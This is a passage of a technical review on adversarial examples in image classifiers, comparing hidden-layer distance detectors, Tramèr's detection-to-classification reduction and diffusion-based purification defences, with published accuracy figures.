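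Ma and colleagues tried to defeat their own detector by adding local dimensionality to the attack's objective, but the attack failed at least 95.7 per cent of the time. Lu and colleagues report that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did get past the same detector in 2018, using high-confidence adversarial examples.

### Distances that depend on variance

Density and local dimensionality both use ordinary distance, which treats every direction in activation space alike. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance instead. They modelled each class as a normal distribution with its own mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. The squared distance from a hidden state h to class c is

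(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

and the score uses the nearest class. Along principal components with variances λᵢ, this equals Σ yᵢ²/λᵢ, where yᵢ is the displacement along component i. A displacement of 0.1 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 therefore adds 100 to the squared distance, whereas a displacement of 3 in a direction with a standard deviation of 3 adds only 1.

Lee and colleagues measured this distance at the end of each block of layers in two convolutional architectures, after averaging each channel over the image. They combined the distances using weights learned from attacked images. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, distances from earlier blocks often separated attacked images better than distances from the last block. The attack was DeepFool, which looks for a short step across the decision boundary.

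Ma and colleagues had found the clearest separation at the end of the network. The two results come from different networks and attacks, but the choice of distance could also explain why the separation was clearest in different layers. Euclidean distance depends mainly on high-variance directions, so a small, abnormal displacement in an early layer may be hidden by the normal differences between images, whereas the Mahalanobis distance enlarges that displacement.

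Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, investigated why this distance works even though its assumption of a shared covariance is unrealistic. They examined the 512 units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. A simple classifier using all 512 principal components was 94.1 per cent accurate. It was just as accurate with only the nine highest-variance components, but its accuracy fell to 20.5 per cent with only the other 503. Attacked images nevertheless varied much more than clean ones along many of the low-variance components.

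They then replaced the separate class distributions with a single normal distribution and left out the nine components with the most variance, and the scores hardly changed. The table gives AUCs for ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The first three rows are from Lee and colleagues, and the last is from Kamoi and Kobayashi.

| Score | Fast gradient sign | Basic iterative | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
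| Kernel density and confidence | 81.2% | 82.3% | 81.1% | 55.9% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 99.7% | 96.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.9% | 99.6% | 91.6% | 95.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one distribution, without the top nine components | 100.0% | 99.5% | 90.9% | 95.3% |

Each detector was trained on examples of the attack it was tested on. When Lee and colleagues' detector was trained only on the fast gradient sign method, its AUC fell to 78.1 per cent on DeepFool and 93.9 per cent on Carlini–Wagner examples. DeepFool was also harder to detect on CIFAR-100, where the AUC for a DenseNet was 77.6 per cent even when the detector was trained on DeepFool examples.

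Kamoi and Kobayashi's results weaken the causal claim for the last hidden layer. With ten classes, the differences between the class scores depend on only nine directions in that layer, so moving the hidden state along any of the other 503 cannot change the label. If those nine directions roughly match the top nine components, as seems likely from the accuracies, then most of what makes the hidden state unusual does not contribute to the error, just as the change in x₃ does not in the two-layer example.

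However, the accuracies come from a classifier fitted to clean images, so they don't show how the network's own output weights respond to the much larger displacements that attacks produce. A direct test would remove the displacement along the low-variance components and check whether the network then predicts the correct label. Even if it didn't, an off-manifold displacement in an earlier layer could still have caused the error.

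### Moving hidden states back

In *Fortified Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018) tried to make such a correction inside the network by identifying hidden states that lie off the manifold of normal ones and mapping them back to parts of it where the network performs well. They reported greater robustness to standard attacks, whether or not the attacker could see inside the network, and found that the correction worked better in hidden layers than on the input.

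This supports a causal role for off-manifold hidden states, because the correction wouldn't help if the attack had already moved the hidden state along the manifold to another class. In the two-layer example, the correction would move (−1, 1) to the closest natural hidden state, (−1, 0), which the network still wrongly assigns to class B.

Robustness could also have improved because adding the correction made the network less sensitive in general. Lamb and colleagues considered whether their method merely gave attackers misleading gradients, but their experiments suggest that this was not the main reason for the improvement.

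### Attacked images with ordinary hidden states

Standard attacks seek a wrong label without constraining the hidden state, but an attacker can also aim directly for an ordinary hidden state. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a 2015 attack in which Sabour and colleagues altered an image within an L-infinity budget so that its activations in a chosen layer resembled those of a target image from another class. When they converted the activations back into images, the results resembled the target.

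A resemblance judged by eye shows that a small change in pixels can replace much of the visual content a layer encodes, but it doesn't establish how close two hidden states are compared with the usual distance between those of natural images.

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports a similar result for the layer just before the class scores. The method adjusts one of two random images until its hidden state is close to that of the other. In networks without adversarial training, the two images still looked completely different to a person after this adjustment.

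This is less surprising given the number of dimensions involved. To match a target in a layer of 512 units, an attacker has to satisfy 512 conditions and can adjust 3,072 pixel values. If the conditions were linear and independent, there would always be a solution, though not necessarily one within the perturbation budget or the permitted range of pixel values.

If the match is exact, all later layers that depend only on this one produce the same values as for the target image, so measuring them can't reveal the attack. Earlier layers may still differ because the two images have different pixels, so an attacked image can be unusual in early layers even when it is ordinary in later ones.

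Even without such matching, attacks tend to move hidden states towards another class. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared attacked and real images in the last convolutional layer. Many attacked images were far from real images of their original class, and the great majority had moved closer to real images of the target class. A hidden state can move towards natural images of another class and also show the unusual displacement that Kamoi and Kobayashi measured, as happens in the first layer of the two-layer example.

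### Lower dimension in the gradients

*GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) reports that attacked images have a lower intrinsic dimension than natural ones. This seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, but *GradID* measured gradients of the loss with respect to the network's weights, mostly in the last layer, rather than hidden states.

The two studies also concern different geometric properties. Ma and colleagues measured the local dimensionality of each attacked point relative to its normal neighbours, while the main hypothesis of *GradID* concerns the dimension of a whole set of attacked points. If every point on a flat sheet moves the same distance at right angles to it, the moved points still form a two-dimensional sheet, yet each has a high local dimensionality relative to the original sheet. The two findings would therefore be compatible even if they described the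 same space.

The formula for the last layer's gradient suggests why its dimension might fall. For a hidden state h, predicted probabilities p and true label y, the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights is

(p − e_y) hᵀ

where e_y has a 1 in the position of the true label and zeros elsewhere. If an attack makes the network confidently wrong, p − e_y is close to 1 for the wrong class, −1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Ten classes allow only 90 such vectors. For a correctly classified image, p − e_y is usually small, but its entries can vary continuously in size and proportion, which gives the natural gradients additional ways to vary.

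Razmjoo and colleagues used this difference to build a detector, which adds the gradient of a new image to a set of natural gradients and measures how the estimated dimension changes. They report detection rates of 92.7 to 100 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 85.4 to 95.3 per cent on a set of more complex photographs, mainly against attacks not designed to evade the detector.

These rates are hard to interpret because the method calculates the loss with the true label, even for the image being tested. Anyone who knew the true label could detect every successful attack by comparing that label with the network's prediction. If the method used the predicted label instead, an attacked image that the network classified confidently would have a small gradient, much like a clean image. The detector also flags values outside the 10th to 90th percentile range of clean images, so it should flag about a fifth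 of clean images, but the reported rates cover only attacked images.

### Transformers, image-text models and language models

The detector scores from Feinman, Ma, Lu, Lee, Kamoi and their colleagues all come from convolutional networks, mostly trained on images of 32 × 32 pixels or smaller. They are weak evidence about transformers, which process an image or text as a sequence of vectors. In most transformers, each layer adds its result to its input, as in a ResNet, so an unusual displacement persists unless a later layer cancels it. This might make attacked inputs easier to distinguish in later layers, but it doesn't prevent an attack from moving a hidden state towards another class.

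For models that link images with text, the *GeoDetect* results mentioned earlier suggest that attacked images produce unusual hidden states. Salvatore and colleagues provide indirect evidence from CLIP, whose similarity score is the cosine of the angle between an image's vector and a caption's. The noise images they optimised came within about 53 degrees of the caption, whereas photographs are typically about 73 degrees from a vague caption. This is another case of overshoot, but the images started as noise, so the result doesn't show where a slightly altered photograph would land.

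Language models are harder to fit into this framework. Text consists of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't make an arbitrarily small change to it, and an altered prompt usually looks different to a reader. Researchers can still measure how far the altered prompt's hidden states lie from those of normal prompts. However, a string of optimised nonsense might produce unusual hidden states simply because it is nonsense, so a fair comparison would need a baseline of harmless nonsense of the same length, similar to random noise for images. Detection scores from image classifiers give little reason to expect a particular result in language models.

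## What each answer implies for detecting attacks by distance

High detection scores against a few attacks don't show that distance will separate a new attack from clean inputs. The reasons to expect that it will or won't depend on the explanation of adversarial examples.

### Directions that the data hardly use

If networks are fragile because training left or created high sensitivity off the manifold, attacked images should lie off the manifold in pixel space. A detector that works on pixels may still miss them, because clean images don't lie exactly on the manifold either. Random noise with a standard deviation of one grey level (1/255) moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.22, while the attacks in Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment moved images by only 0.30 on average.

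Hidden layers offer a better chance of detection, since on this explanation the network amplifies the attack much more than it amplifies noise. The attack remains detectable if the displacement still looks unusual in the hidden layer, but leftover weights don't guarantee that. The perturbation that Melamed and colleagues construct pushes each hidden unit up or down according to the sign of its output weight, so the hidden state moves mainly along the direction the output layer uses to determine the class. Natural inputs from the two classes also differ along that direction, so the hidden state may look less unusual than the pixels do.

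Detection should be easier if the network learned its sensitivity from patterns with low variance, as in boundary tilting. In the earlier classifier with two inputs, a shift of just over 0.02 put a point ten standard deviations from the centre of either class. A detector would detect this shift only if it used a distance scaled by variance, such as the Mahalanobis distance.

### A whitened distance in 512 dimensions

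The Mahalanobis distance is also called a whitened distance because it rescales every principal component to have the same variance in clean data. Suppose a layer has 512 units and its clean hidden states are normally distributed. Each component then adds the square of a standard normal variable, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, to the squared distance. The squared distance therefore has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of √1,024, or 32. A threshold of about 565 on the squared distance gives false alarms on 5 per cent of clean inputs.

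An attack that shifts the hidden state by s standard deviations adds s² to the average squared distance. That average must rise by 53 to reach the threshold, so the detector catches half of all attacks when s is about 7.3. In directions with a standard deviation of 0.01, a shift of that size has a length of 0.073. In directions with a standard deviation of 0.1, a shift of the same length is 0.73 standard deviations and adds about 0.5. The detector then flags 5.2 per cent of attacked inputs, hardly more than the 5 per cent of clean inputs it flags by mistake.

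In the low-variance directions, the detector catches half of the attacks that shift the hidden state by 7.3 standard deviations. It catches about 11 per cent of attacks with half that shift and over 99.9 per cent of those with twice that shift. If the defender knew in advance which single component to watch, a shift of about two standard deviations would be enough to catch half the attacks. Detection by the full distance requires a larger shift because that distance also includes the ordinary variation of the other 511 components.

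The attacks that Kamoi and Kobayashi studied resemble the case that is favourable for detection by distance. But the low-variance components that those attacks disturbed contributed little to classification, so another attack may not need to disturb them.

Detection also depends on the choice of distance. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) describes a variant of the Mahalanobis distance that subtracts the squared distance from a single normal distribution fitted to all the classes together. Along a component with the same mean and variance in every class, the two distances are equal and cancel. If the low-variance components in the example were of this kind, the shift of 7.3 standard deviations would not affect the variant's score.

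### Errors on the data's support

An on-manifold adversarial example is at distance zero from the manifold, so even a perfect estimate of that distance can't distinguish it from a natural input. Measuring distance at a hidden layer doesn't help, because the example is a possible natural input and its hidden state is therefore a possible natural hidden state. A whitened distance may flag the example for being rare, but it will flag equally rare clean inputs just as often.

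Other signals may reveal such errors. On Squiggles, most of the errors that Kindermans and Staats found on the manifold were close to the true class boundary, so a system that referred ambiguous curves to a person could catch many of them. It would also refer ambiguous curves that nobody had attacked.

### Very large class regions

Salvatore and colleagues argue that the region a standard network assigns to a class fills nearly all of image space. If so, an attacker can choose from many misclassified points near any photograph. The attack succeeds if the detector accepts even one that is within the perturbation budget.

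In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) propose a simpler model, in which a small perturbation causes an error when its component along one adversarial direction exceeds a critical length. An attacker could then choose the other components freely, as long as the perturbation stayed small. Liu and Wei tested the model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by rotating perturbations of fixed length from random directions towards the adversarial one. For most images, accuracy dropped sharply once the perturbation pointed far enough in that direction, as the model predicts.

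Suppose the critical length is 0.30 and the attacker has an L2 budget of 1.74. After using 0.30 to cause the error, the attacker can still add a perpendicular change of up to √(1.74² − 0.30²), or about 1.71, in any combination of the other 3,071 directions. Some of the resulting images may have ordinary hidden states, although the number of options doesn't guarantee it.

A large dimension also doesn't guarantee that a class region comes close to the natural images of another class. Two flat surfaces with 3,060 and 20 dimensions, placed at random in a 3,072-dimensional space, would normally meet in an eight-dimensional set. If class regions were placed this way, the cat region would intersect the manifold of dog photographs. Yet the standard network that Salvatore and colleagues tested classifies 94.8 per cent of natural images correctly, so training must keep the regions mostly clear of photographs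 from other classes. Detection depends on the width of the remaining gap, which the regions' dimension doesn't determine.

The noise-like samples from standard networks would also be easy to detect, unlike the recognisable animals from the most robust networks. Distance-based detection may therefore become harder as classifiers become more robust, because the attacks that still work would have to resemble natural images of the wrong class. The detector scores described earlier do not test this prediction.

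### From detection to robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a result that applies to every detector, whichever explanation is correct. A detector here either labels an input or rejects it, and it is robust on an image at radius ε if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within distance ε. Tramèr showed how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust on at least as many images at radius ε/2.

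The classifier uses the detector's label whenever the detector accepts an input. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. If an attacker has moved a clean image by at most ε/2, the search always succeeds, because the clean image is within range and the detector accepts it. Any accepted input it finds is at most ε/2 from the attacked image, and therefore at most ε from the clean one. The detector is robust at that distance, so the label must be correct.

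The concentric spheres, which lie 0.3 apart, illustrate the factor of two. A detector that rejects every point not on a sphere withstands any perturbation shorter than 0.3, because a shorter move can't reach the other sphere. A classifier that never rejects, and instead assigns each point to the nearer sphere, withstands only perturbations shorter than 0.15.

The reduction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, one can build a detector for radius ε that rejects an input whenever the classifier gives a different label to another input within ε/2. This detector may also reject clean images on which the classifier isn't robust.

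Both constructions require a search through a high-dimensional ball, which is intractable for a deep network, so a good detector doesn't provide a practical robust classifier. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because the conversion needs no new training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation. Adversarial training can already reach 100 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but much less on new ones.

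Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims about 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The table shows three detectors discussed earlier.

| Detector | Dataset and attack budget | Robust accuracy implied by the detection results | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
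| Ma and colleagues | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |

Classifiers have improved since then, but the figure for Lee and colleagues still looks implausible. It implies 81 per cent robust accuracy at 10/255, whereas one of the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues tested reaches 71 per cent at the smaller budget of 8/255.

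The comparison treats detection rates against particular attacks as if they held against every attack within the perturbation budget. A paper that reports only those rates has not necessarily claimed that they hold more widely. Detectors that did well against fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who knew about them.

Passing Tramèr's check does not prove that a detector works. The method of Razmjoo and colleagues should flag about 20 per cent of clean images and missed up to 7.3 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 images. Subtracting both from 100 leaves a robust accuracy of 72.7 per cent, before subtracting the classifier's ordinary errors. If the attack budget was 8/255, as in their other experiments, the method passes the check, because Tramèr gives a higher figure, 79 per cent, for the best classifier at 4/255. Yet the method calculates its score from the true label of the image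 it is testing.

Computation also makes exceptions possible. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, construct an artificial task in which each question has many valid answers. On this task, a defender that computes after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model trained with similar resources. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions. They also point out that Tramèr's theorem concerns bounded perturbations, so it doesn't apply when the attacker may submit any input.

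### Moving images back to the manifold

The classifier in Tramèr's proof replaces a rejected input with a nearby one that the detector accepts. Several practical defences work similarly, but they replace every input with an estimate of a nearby natural image and classify the estimate. MagNet rebuilds the input with an autoencoder. Defense-GAN searches for the latent code from which its generator produces the image closest to the input.

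These defences test whether the off-manifold part of an attack causes the error. If it does, removing that part should restore the correct label. Kindermans and Staats note that defences built on this idea, including Defense-GAN and PixelDefend, have a poor record.

That record doesn't refute the causal claim, because new attacks can target the projection and the classifier together. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a classifier with a perfect projection withstands perturbations up to half the on-manifold distance. For their VGG network on CIFAR-10, the guaranteed distance would be 0.24 per cent of an image's length, about ten times the distance the unprotected network withstood. An average CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 30, so the guaranteed L2 distance is only about 0.07. A perfect projection could therefore remove most of the off-manifold weakness and still fail against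 attacks of the usual size, which go up to 1.74.

Diffusion purification is the main current version of this defence. The best-known method, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Its original 2022 evaluation reported 70.64 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Under the stronger tests recommended in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), the estimate fell to 46.84 per cent, and *ADBM* (2024) lowered it to 45.83 per cent. A later test that controlled the method's randomness lowered it further, to 16.8 per cent.

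Liu and Wei explain that randomness matters so much because purification draws new random numbers each time. An attacker who computes a perturbation for one draw therefore faces a different function at test time. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy was 71.9 per cent with fresh random numbers and 23.7 per cent when the attack and the test used the same ones. On ImageNet, at 4/255, using the same numbers lowered it from 63.7 to 29.5 per cent. Keeping the random numbers secret may still help a defender, but that is not evidence that returning to the manifold corrects errors.

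Weaker tests still produce much higher robust accuracy. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports 89.07 per cent for a new purifier, using a test that approximates the purifier's gradients. DiffPure scores 81.45 per cent on the same test, higher than in its original evaluation.

The 23.7 per cent that remains with fixed randomness supports a role for off-manifold displacement. Purification doesn't recover the clean image, and in one comparison it increased the average L2 distance to that image from 1.08 to 3.64. But with fixed random numbers, it moves a clean image and its perturbed versions to nearly the same place, shrinking perturbations from an average length of 1.00 to 0.24.

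Liu and Wei derive this effect for normally distributed data. If each step moves an image towards higher density with step size h, it multiplies a perturbation along a principal component with variance σ² by

1 − h/σ²

With h = 0.009, one step leaves 10 per cent of a perturbation in a direction with variance 0.01, but 99 per cent in a direction with variance 1. Purification therefore mainly removes the normal part of an attack and preserves the tangential part. Real diffusion models showed a similar pattern.

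Across three versions of the method and several noise levels, robust accuracy was higher when purification shrank random perturbations more. Liu and Wei could roughly predict robust accuracy from the size of attack the unprotected classifier withstands. For the version that reached 23.7 per cent, they predicted 26.0 to 27.8 per cent. If attacks worked mainly through their tangential parts, this kind of shrinking should have helped much less.

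Purification should fail, however, against misclassified images that are already close to natural ones. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) tested five purifiers against AdvDiff, an attack that generates its images with a diffusion model. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 21.56 to 33.97 per cent, while accuracy on clean images was above 95 per cent. These results are consistent with the prediction, but some generated images may not clearly belong to their intended class.

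Purification also takes extra computation for every input. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Croce and colleagues tested defences that adapt at test time. None of these defences improved on fixed ones, and all of them increased the computation needed for inference.

### What a distance test can still do

A distance test takes comparatively little compute, and it can catch attacks that aren't designed to evade it. An attacker who only wants a wrong label has no reason to keep the hidden state typical, and may move it along low-variance directions far past the test's threshold.

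Alarms are harder to act on when attacks are rare, because more of them are false. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and the detector catches half of the attacks with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, only about one alarm in 100 is genuine. A stricter threshold helps. In the 512-dimensional example, reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent raises the shift that the detector catches half the time from 7.3 to only 10.2 standard deviations, although the detector then catches only about 7 per cent of attacks at 7.3.

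A distance-based detector can also make attacks harder for an attacker who knows about it. A perfect detector would leave only attacks on the manifold, which did far less damage on Squiggles than pixel attacks. Real detectors allow some displacement in every direction, so they restrict the attacker less.

A high detection rate on known attacks cannot guarantee that an accepted input is safe, because an untested attack might still succeed. A guarantee requires a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget. Tramèr found that the best proven results for detectors and classifiers match the reduction closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector achieved 37 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255, and a certified classifier 39 per cent at 4/255. The option to reject inputs roughly doubled the budget the proofs could cover.
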